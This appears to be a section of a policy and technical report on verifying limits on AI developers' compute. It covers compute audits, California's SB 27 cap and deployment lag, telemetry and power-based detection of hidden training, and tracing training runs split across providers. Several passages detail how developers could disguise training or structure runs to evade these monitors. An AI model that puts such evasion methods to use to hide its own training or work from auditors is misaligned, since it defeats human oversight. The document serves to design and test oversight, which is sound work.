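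If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, then for 500,000 H100-equivalents over two weeks it comes to about 10 million GPU-hours. That is as much as 30,000 chips running without a break. At 40% utilisation they would perform

1.008 × 10^7 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the company could hide the same amount in every report and put it all into one run, it would pass 10^26 FLOP after seven reports, or 14 weeks.

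The same error matters much less for a limit on research as a whole. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities work. A company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the rule allows but still less than a third of the 66% in the example account. An audit with a 6% error could confirm that a company had cut research deeply, but it would be far too coarse to rule out a single forbidden training run.

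### Pursuing an unexplained remainder

An auditor who finds hours missing should first check that the gap is real. New racks may have started running halfway through the period, a lease may have ended early, or someone may have used the wrong conversion ratio. If the logged jobs instead add up to more than the capacity, the company has either counted some twice or used chips that it left off the inventory.

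The auditor should next check where and when the unexplained hours occurred. The example at the start of this section had 6 million of them. Spread evenly, that is 12 hours on each of 500,000 chips, which looks like faulty logging or gaps between jobs. But it could also be about 18,000 chips in one building for the entire two weeks. Those chips could perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, and a training run would be an obvious possibility. An auditor who sees only the company-wide total cannot distinguish between these cases, so the company has to break down its account by site, by cluster and preferably by hour.

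The auditor can then use records that others keep for their own purposes, such as a landlord's invoices, maintenance tickets and logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Electrical measurements can help check hours that a company declares as idle or spent on inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current flowing into a GPU and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 18,000 chips would produce about 2,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would want to limit the check to a sample of suspect machines.

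Hours with a false label still add up to the right total, but an auditor can check the label against the token counts in the log. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a million GPU-hours at 10% utilisation should produce about 1.8 trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. If the log shows only 200 billion, nearly nine-tenths of the hours need another explanation. The check is coarse because utilisation in inference varies widely with the model and the length of the conversations. Auditors can remove much of that uncertainty by comparing a suspicious cluster with the same company's other clusters running the same model.

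If the records don't show what the chips were used for, the auditor has to talk to people. The AI Futures Project imagines auditors with the same access as privileged employees, able to read the code behind a job and question its owner. It also says that if penalties were harsh enough, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough on their own to verify an allocation. That seems more likely to work for a large run, which takes many people, than for a few mislabelled experiments.

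Some hours will still be unexplained, and the auditor should count them as capabilities research. If the 6 million hours (3.6% of capacity) were never explained, the auditor would record just under 70% for a company that reported 66%. This rule gives the company a reason to keep good logs, and it errs towards false positives, as Westover and Sheffield's definition does. The auditor should also carry the unexplained hours forward from one report to the next, because a gap of a few per cent is unremarkable in any one fortnight but less so if it recurs in the same building every time.

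### Where a false figure carries liability

A company that published a misleading pie chart of its compute use in a blog post would risk little more than embarrassment. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. The law forbids materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) ties that term to incidents such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A percentage of compute is not obviously a claim about such a risk, so the company would need to commit to the disclosure in its framework to bring it under the rule on compliance statements.

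Penalties under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation and only the state attorney general can sue, so the law is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on chips. Dean and Larsen therefore want the figures reported as soon as possible in financial disclosures or under a regulation with stronger penalties. A listed American company that misstates a material fact in its accounts may face action from the securities regulator and its own shareholders, and its chief executive must personally certify the annual report. But privately held developers do not file such reports, and a company could argue that a few percentage points of research compute are not material to investors.

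Dean and Larsen list risks that would remain even under strong liability, including deception by executives and internal conspiracies that the leadership knows nothing about. They expect liability to help mainly because a board that may have to answer for the company's figures will want its own staff to check them.

### California's SB 27

A California bill would set a legal limit on such figures. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the percentage of compute that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and AI agents. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier R&D in the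 past 12 months. The cap would apply from 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

The bill would also impose a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model in its own research. During that time the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier R&D. The bill leaves the length of the lag blank too.

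White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes proposed legislation that would require developers to publish monthly reports on their models and how they allocate compute. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum share of compute for safety or limit the rate of progress in other ways.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which gives their criticisms some extra weight. They object that independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit until then. In the meantime, California would be enforcing the cap using self-reported figures.

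They also think companies could manipulate the measure, because the bill counts operations instead of chip time and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company splits its chips equally between research, at 40% utilisation, and customer service, at 20%. Research accounts for 50% of the total if the company counts the operations its chips could have performed, but 67% if it counts the operations they did perform. The company would naturally report the lower figure. A single prescribed method, based on chip time and fixed conversion ratios, would remove most of this freedom.

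Their main concern is an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold may outperform the older, larger models that the lag would permit. A company could therefore automate its research with small models and lose little, and it might escape the cap in the same way. A frontier developer could also leave research to start-ups that use its models without either restriction, and get the results later.

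Each violation would carry a daily fine of $1 million or a percentage of the company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, just over a third of the smallest research budget the bill covers, so the severity of the fines depends heavily on the missing percentage.

The timetable is also a difficulty, because California bills normally take effect the following January and an April start would need the two-thirds vote that the state requires for urgent laws. Congress might also override state laws on AI-model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal bill that would do so for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

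### Objections to caps, and rival rules

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that early reactions to SB 27 from people who work on AI were mostly friendly. One exception was an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who worries about fractional compute caps but supports other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would have thought it too risky a year earlier.

Capping the fraction of compute used for capabilities research does not limit the absolute amount of research. Cutting that fraction from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in a little over two years. The company could also buy more chips to serve customers, which would lower the percentage without reducing its research. A young laboratory with few customers uses almost all its compute for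 research, so it would have to rent out most of its chips or switch them off to comply. An absolute limit in GPU-hours would avoid these problems, but it would need constant revision as chips improve.

Supporters of caps also have reservations. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by one year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent a disaster on its own. The AI Futures Project also points out that a cap set at a constant percentage produces most of its delay while systems are still relatively weak, although delay would be more valuable later. This is the best argument for combining a cap with a deployment lag, which has the most effect once AI does most of the research. The group's August paper suggested a lag of nine months.

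Lifland argues that auditing a lag takes nearly the same evidence as auditing a cap, even though a lag limits which models a company uses rather than how much compute it uses. The auditor must show that no internal job ran a restricted model and must separate internal use from customer use. The company could also have an outside firm do research with the new model and hand back the results, or run the model on chips that the auditor does not know about. To rule these out, the auditor needs a complete account of the company's chips and what they are used for.

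Rules that delay only large training runs would need less information about everyday research. Lifland objects that researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay. The unused improvements would pile up and produce a sudden jump when training resumed, and another country might steal them before then. How much this matters depends on how far algorithms can advance without large runs to test them on.

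Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to take their models below a common perplexity limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. An auditor could test the declared models without classifying any research jobs. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect advances made after the initial training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but rank it below other measures, partly because companies could game it. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

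IFP objects to slowing research before there is evidence of danger, since more advanced AI may bring economic growth and new medicines. Its scheme would move compute and staff to other work, such as building new applications, only once automated research passed the danger threshold, so a regulator might not need to cap compute for years. The regulator would still need records of compute use from before the threshold was passed to tell how much compute a company had moved.

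## Recognising training from power and utilisation readings

The records behind a cap or a disclosure start from the company's own labels. One important label is whether a job is training or inference. An auditor can get independent evidence of this without reading any code, because the two load a chip differently. Identifying the type of job from such external signs is called workload classification. Compute providers are well placed to do it because they already collect many of these signs for billing and to keep their machines running.

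### What a compute provider already records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, sorted the information a provider can hold into levels, drawing partly on interviews with commercial providers:

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it already? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes |
| Billing | Chips ordered, hours used | Yes |
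| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Server and chip | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do |
| Code and data | Training script, dataset, settings | No, and most cannot inspect it |

Billing records are the least informative source, though customers can hardly falsify them because the provider itself supplies the machines. An order for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections suggests training, and the hours used set an upper limit on the size of the run, but a popular product could require the same order. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected cluster and chip readings from a leading training run to show fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic with the internet. A customer could alter a job to change these readings, though this would probably slow it down.

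Heim and colleagues propose that a provider list the hardware configurations large enough for frontier training and check only the customers who use them. The provider would verify each customer's identity, ask what the chips are for, compare the answer with an automatic classification of the workload and follow up where the result is unclear.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. The backward pass calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The final phase updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic for the same number of tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that training also takes about three times as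 much energy, and that no disguise can avoid this extra energy use without stopping the model from learning.

The argument holds when the number of tokens is known, but an auditor who reads only a power meter doesn't know it. A chip busy serving customers can look much like one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on one type of H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. The auditor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time, because a single average isn't enough to identify training.

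Large training runs draw power in a distinctive rhythm. Thousands of chips process different batches, exchange their corrections to the model and wait for the slowest chip before starting the next step. Power rises while they compute and falls while they communicate, roughly once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite sudden cluster-wide fluctuations of tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Inference does not need this synchronisation, because customers' requests are independent of one another. Its power use varies instead because reading a prompt works the chip harder than generating the answer.

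Scher and Thiergart think a developer could probably smooth out the surge at the start of a training run with little loss of speed. The rhythm of the training steps is better evidence, because it comes from the way the chips work together to train the model.

### The Rahman and Tajdari experiment

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could recognise training using only the readings that ordinary Nvidia chips report. They recorded nine readings once a second: chip utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting these does not measurably slow the job. The readings contain no code, training data or weights, though a company may still regard them as sensitive.

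The experiment covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else.

For their main result, the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages, fluctuations and signs of repetition. They fed these to a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. The version they designed for practical use has one forest to separate AI work from everything else and another to separate training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so a training job cannot pass as inference just by drawing as much power as inference usually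 does.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. On undisguised jobs, accuracy stayed above 99% even for a chip model the researchers had left out when building the classifier.

They then invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier to recognise them. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on new disguises, they held back one family at a time. Detection averaged about 92%, and fell below 90% for only five families. The hardest disguises to detect came from the last round, in which the evader had studied the inner workings of the previous classifier. Detection rates for these ranged from 43% to 87%.

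Even the 43–87% figure applies only if the auditor has already retrained on other disguises from the same round. Detection ranged from 6% to 100% with the classifier the evader had studied. An auditor should therefore keep the classifier secret, replace it often and save the raw readings to recheck old jobs with each new version. Storing the readings is feasible because the 60-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would generate about 2.3 trillion numbers, which would fit on a few hard drives.

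The detection rate was lowest for fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights. Changing so few weights limits what the training can achieve, so the low detection rate matters more for a rule against secretly modifying a model than for one against training a new model from scratch.

The results hold only if nobody forges the readings or replaces the monitoring software, and if the channel carrying the readings is authenticated so that nobody can substitute readings from an innocent job. A cloud provider checking a customer can largely meet these conditions because it controls the machine. A company that owns its chips controls all the software that reports on them, so the auditor would need hardware that protects the readings.

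The experiment was also small. No run used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, whereas a leading model trains on thousands of times as many. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, and the detection rate for their disguised multi-GPU runs, at least 99.6%, supports this. But they did not test clusters of several servers, chips from other makers, or systems serving many users at once. The last gap matters because a developer would most plausibly hide a training run in a system busy serving customers.

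### Few real cases among many alarms

Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At the rates in the experiment, it would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only a quarter of the alarms would be real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

where p is the share of jobs that are training and recall is the share of training jobs that the classifier catches. In the experiment about 97% of the alarms were correct, but there 62% of the runs were training. Here it is 1%.

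An auditor looking for hidden training has an even harder task, because customers will declare most training jobs honestly. If they declared 98 of the 100, the auditor would have to find two undeclared runs among about 305 alarms. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The calculation treats the rates as if they applied to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows. A day contains 2,880 windows, so one inference job could set off 88 false alarms a day. An auditor could avoid nearly all of them by acting only when most of a job's windows looked like training, provided the errors were random. They probably aren't, because an unusual inference job may resemble training from start to finish. Finding the error rate per job would require a trial on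 real customers' jobs.

Filtering jobs by size greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter and 20 of these are training, the same rates produce about 20 correct alarms and between five and six false ones. A provider can easily ask six customers for an explanation. It can also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more training. How much evidence it should demand depends on what an alarm leads to. A regulator can tolerate many false alarms if each prompts only a question, but very few if each suspends a customer's service.

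### Methods that need less trust or more access

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated workload classification ready for use where the customer cooperates, but not yet against deliberate evasion. He also noted that no published study had measured false positives in detecting training from power use. Several groups have since tested power measurements that don't depend on the operator's software.

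For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The weight update stood out most clearly, because it is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic and so produces a brief dip in power.

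The researchers also tried four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. When they held back one disguise at a time, their detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them, but only 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, although they designed the rule with this disguise in mind. An auditor who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the operator's readings, but needs access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. That is practical for a sample of machines, but not for all 50,000. Companies may also object, because attacks cited by Gargiulo and Kulp used similar measurements to recover a model's design and weights.

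A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find the once-a-second rhythm of training in a whole site's power use. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon fails. The paper uses a tracking method from sonar that follows the drift. The method needs only two readings a second and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

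Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the tracker. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day's data still exposed at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an auditor watching 100 innocent sites would expect one false alarm every ten days. In small training runs, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, and a developer would have to hide those extra GPU-hours from the compute account.

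These figures come from simulated power data in which one job dominates the site. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the method detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. It also covers only training in which the chips work in step. A real data centre running several large jobs would be a much better test.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that a cheater may control both the computer and the chip. Their auditor sends the chip a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. Another version tests the memory:

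1. The auditor fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a question that the chip can answer only by reading that data.
3. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

These tests show how busy a chip is, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues do not give error rates. Running the puzzles continuously uses power and slows legitimate work, and the memory test fills most of an 80 GB chip's memory while it runs. The method therefore best suits chips that a company declares idle, where the auditor's data displaces nothing useful and any heavy use is suspicious.

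Deeper access to the chip allows more specific checks. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed performance counters, which record the operations and memory traffic inside a chip, to check the size of a model during inference. This could expose a provider that secretly serves a smaller model than it advertises. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of whether the method accepts a true claim about a model's minimum size and rejects one set 25% too high. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a job would take 13 to 54 times as long while the counters are being collected, which is practical for a brief spot check but not for continuous monitoring.

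### Reinforcement learning and the blurred line

All of these classifiers assume that a job is mostly training or mostly inference. Reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model attempts tasks using ordinary inference and the developer then trains it on the results.

By a rough calculation, inference can take more than half of the chip time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. At the utilisation figures used earlier, 10% for inference and 40% for training, generating a token takes a third more chip time than training on it. If the developer trains on every attempt exactly once, inference takes about 57% of the chip time, and the share rises if the developer discards some attempts.

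The training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list do not include reinforcement learning. Their closest test used disguised runs that mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this family of runs detected 87% of them on average, and after retraining it detected all of them. Mixing in inference therefore does not by itself make training undetectable, provided that the same chips also update the weights.

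But a developer can generate the attempts on one group of chips and train on another. A classifier would then correctly label the generating chips as inference, and nothing in their power use would reveal that the output will train a model. If the rule counts the whole reinforcement-learning stage, an auditor relying on the classifier would miss more than half of the chip time. Traffic records could help, because the generating chips must send their attempts to the training chips and receive updated weights in return. The generating chips also have less reason to exchange data with the internet than chips serving customers do. Without these records, the auditor has to rely on the company's log of which outputs it used for training.

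A further difficulty is that inference can make a system more capable. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a developer can compensate for a smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer or try many answers. He suggests, as an illustration, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 with this extra inference. An auditor who detected the smaller run and measured it perfectly would still find it below both the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold of 10^26.

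The value of workload classification therefore depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule limits large training runs, auditors can use classification to check a company's declarations and direct inspectors to suspicious clusters. Classification is less useful for enforcing a cap on AI research, because such a cap covers experiments and AI agents that run entirely on inference. An agent writing code for the developer's own researchers may produce the same readings as one writing code for a customer, so the auditor needs to know who requested the work.

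## Following one training run across data centres and providers

A provider that classifies a job correctly still knows only about that job. A developer can train one model across several data centres or providers, and each record may then show a run well below the legal threshold even though the total is above it. Researchers call splitting or altering workloads to avoid a rule "compute structuring". The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit.

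### Ordinary reasons to spread a run out

Most developers who spread a run across sites have an innocent reason, and the most common is probably the need for electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, training clusters may need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply. Utilities take over 55 months to process a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical run across 23 sites near American gas plants with spare capacity. The run would need 4,800 km of optical fibre, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres, and waiting for data would lengthen training by at most 5%.

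Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer one large site wherever they could get the power, but getting it is becoming harder. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that power and cooling limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link chips across regions.

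Reliability is another reason to split a training run. In an ordinary cluster all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team divided the chips into groups that train without waiting for one another. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, using eight groups instead of one raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80%. A developer may also rent from whichever provider has cheap capacity that month, or have to move when a lease ends before the training does.

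Spreading a run across sites is therefore not in itself evidence of evasion. Even deciding what counts as one site can be hard. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio as hundreds of thousands of chips in many linked buildings that work as a single machine. A reporting rule that treated each building separately would split up a run that nobody had tried to hide, so the rule has to apply to the model, wherever it was trained.

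### Jobs in sequence and jobs in parallel

A developer can train a model part of the way, save the weights and continue in another job somewhere else. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes this as the most straightforward way to split a run, because the training itself hardly changes. The developer has to move very little data, and only once per handover. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes, and the working data that moves with them may be several times larger. An auditor watching network traffic would probably miss the transfer.

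Jobs that run at the same time need to communicate much more. Each site usually trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates so that the copies don't drift apart. The developer finishes sooner, but an auditor can look for these exchanges.

### The Seferis and Fist method

Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect both patterns from records that cloud providers mostly collect already. They make five assumptions:

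- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record each job's hardware, duration, speed and data traffic without looking at its contents.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using shared customer identifiers instead of names.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist use the last assumption to judge whether the rule works. Leading runs typically take about 100 days, so they regard the rule as safe if a developer can avoid detection only by training for three years or more, by which time the state of the art will have moved on.

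The method then works as follows:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. A job that the customer declares as training counts as training.
2. For any other job, the provider compares three figures with cut-offs: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training".
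3. The auditor gathers all of the customer's flagged jobs and adds up those that follow one another.
4. The auditor adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
5. The auditor combines the two kinds, and inspects the customer if any total reaches the legal threshold or any combined speed is too high.

The cut-off for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs can together exceed that threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 operations where the legal threshold is 10^26. About 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^24 operations in a month.

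They also argue that a developer can disguise a job only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, and cannot reduce the operations that the training needs. The total number of operations is therefore enough to flag a large job. Relying on this total makes their first step much cruder than classifiers based on power and memory use. It accepts many false alarms in order to pick out jobs worth adding up.

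Suppose a customer runs five jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at three providers, all for the same model:

| Job | Provider | Period | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | January–February | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | B | March–April | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | A | May–June | 3 × 10^25 |
| 4 | B | May–June | 3 × 10^25 |
| 5 | C | May–June | 3 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50% above the American threshold of 10^26. No single job reaches the threshold, and no provider sees more than 6 × 10^25. Even with all the records in one place, the first two sums fall short, and only the combined sum passes the threshold. The longest sequence, with one job from each of the three periods, comes to 9 × 10^25, and so do the three jobs in May and June.

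The method's speed limit would have triggered an inspection long before that. Seferis and Fist want the limit set so low that training a frontier model under it would take three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s. Each job in the example uses more than ten times that many. Plenty of honest customers also run jobs that large, and a regulator would need a large staff to inspect them all. A higher limit would reduce the work, but it would also let slow runs get further before anyone noticed.

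The sums also produce false alarms. A company that trains four unrelated models one after another, each with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the threshold in total without breaking any rule. Providers also seldom know a customer's utilisation, so the method counts the operations the chips could have performed. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.5 times the real figure, and the customer in the table would reach the threshold after two jobs. An inspector can resolve both errors by asking how much computing each job actually did and where its starting weights came from.

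Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through scenarios, but they did not run it on real job records, so nobody knows how many customers it would flag. The method also fails if a customer can disguise training well enough to fool each provider separately, as Rahman and Tajdari point out. The low cut-offs give some protection against this, because the method flags a large job whatever it looks like.

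### How visible the exchanges are

Seferis and Fist claim that distributed training would stand out in network traffic even if developers reduced its communication a thousandfold. This claim can be tested with some arithmetic.

Take a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, with sites that synchronise 100,000 times. Each site sends

2 × 10^12 bytes × 100,000 = 2 × 10^17 bytes

or 200 petabytes. Over 100 days that is 23 gigabytes a second, about 18 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit business internet connection. A developer would need dedicated fibre, which is hard to order discreetly.

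In DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends one accumulated correction. Early experiments reduced communication by a factor of 500 with little loss of quality. With that reduction, the same run would send 400 terabytes, or about 46 megabytes a second, which is under 4% of that business connection's capacity.

For a data centre, 46 megabytes a second is a small amount of traffic. Meta gives each GB200 chip in Prometheus a network connection over 2,000 times as fast. Traffic inside the building would hide the exchanges, so a provider has to measure the traffic that leaves. Even in that traffic, the exchanges would not stand out. By the rough figures used earlier for inference, 20,000 H100s serving a 100-billion-parameter model handle about 10 million tokens a second, or some 40 megabytes a second as plain text.

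The volume of traffic therefore proves little unless the auditor knows what kind of job produces it. Seferis and Fist rely on normal training runs exchanging almost no data with the outside world. That is roughly right, though training jobs do download data and save copies of the weights elsewhere. A training set of 40 trillion tokens is about 160 terabytes of text, within a factor of three of the hidden traffic. But this data flows in, whereas a site in a distributed run also has to send hundreds of terabytes out. An auditor has reason to question a cluster that appears to be training and keeps sending data to another cluster, but the same traffic looks normal if the provider has classified the job as serving customers.

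Developers have since gone well beyond a factor of 500. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run over ordinary internet connections in which the sites synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each correction 146-fold relative to four-byte numbers. In the trillion-parameter example, this technique would cut traffic by a factor of about 2,200, to some 10 megabytes a second of outgoing data, but nobody has shown that it works at that size.

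The regular timing of the exchanges is a better clue than their volume, and Seferis and Fist expect it to form a recognisable pattern. In the Covenant run, 20 minutes of computing alternated with about 70 seconds of communication. But this clue is also getting weaker. Google's decoupled groups communicate in the background while they train, and do not wait for each other. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś and colleagues note that an earlier run synchronised only every 38 minutes, and they think developers could probably mask the pattern. The Covenant sites also never connected directly. Each site uploaded its corrections to commercial cloud storage and downloaded the others' from there, so an auditor looking for traffic between two jobs would need the storage company's records as well.

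Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates the monitoring of internet traffic as very weak against both companies and states. Seferis and Fist see more value in it because they examine a different situation. They assume the auditor has the help of a cloud provider, which knows the size and type of the job as well as its traffic, so traffic can corroborate a suspicion. Rahman considers a developer with its own scattered hardware, where traffic is close to useless because an outside investigator sees only encrypted data.

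Rahman expects chip registries, short-notice inspections and whistleblower programmes to work better. A distributed run is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a registry is more likely to reveal that they are missing. The run also needs people in many places to install and maintain machines, and any of them might report it.

### How large distributed runs have become

The published runs over the public internet are still small:

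| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Not given |

Covenant-72B was the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods when Rahman surveyed them in May 2026. Its training compute was about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. The Pluralis run, which *Agora* (2026) describes, finished in June and was much smaller.

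The run shows that slow connections need not leave chips idle. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The new model did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, and Llama 2 is an old point of comparison, dating from 2023.

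Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. It found that their compute had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs grew fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because it is unclear who would supply the chips when companies that can afford frontier runs can also afford efficient data centres. Internet runs would sooner reach a regulatory threshold set below the frontier. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold.

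Training across several sites can waste compute even when the chips stay busy. Experiments that Epoch AI cites suggest that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP over eight sites would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at a single site. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold loss in efficiency.

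Large companies have published less about training over long distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used thousands of real chips and simulated the runs with millions. With dedicated fibre, the scale of a run depends mainly on money and permits, so the modest size of runs over the internet is a poor guide to what a large company could do between its own sites.

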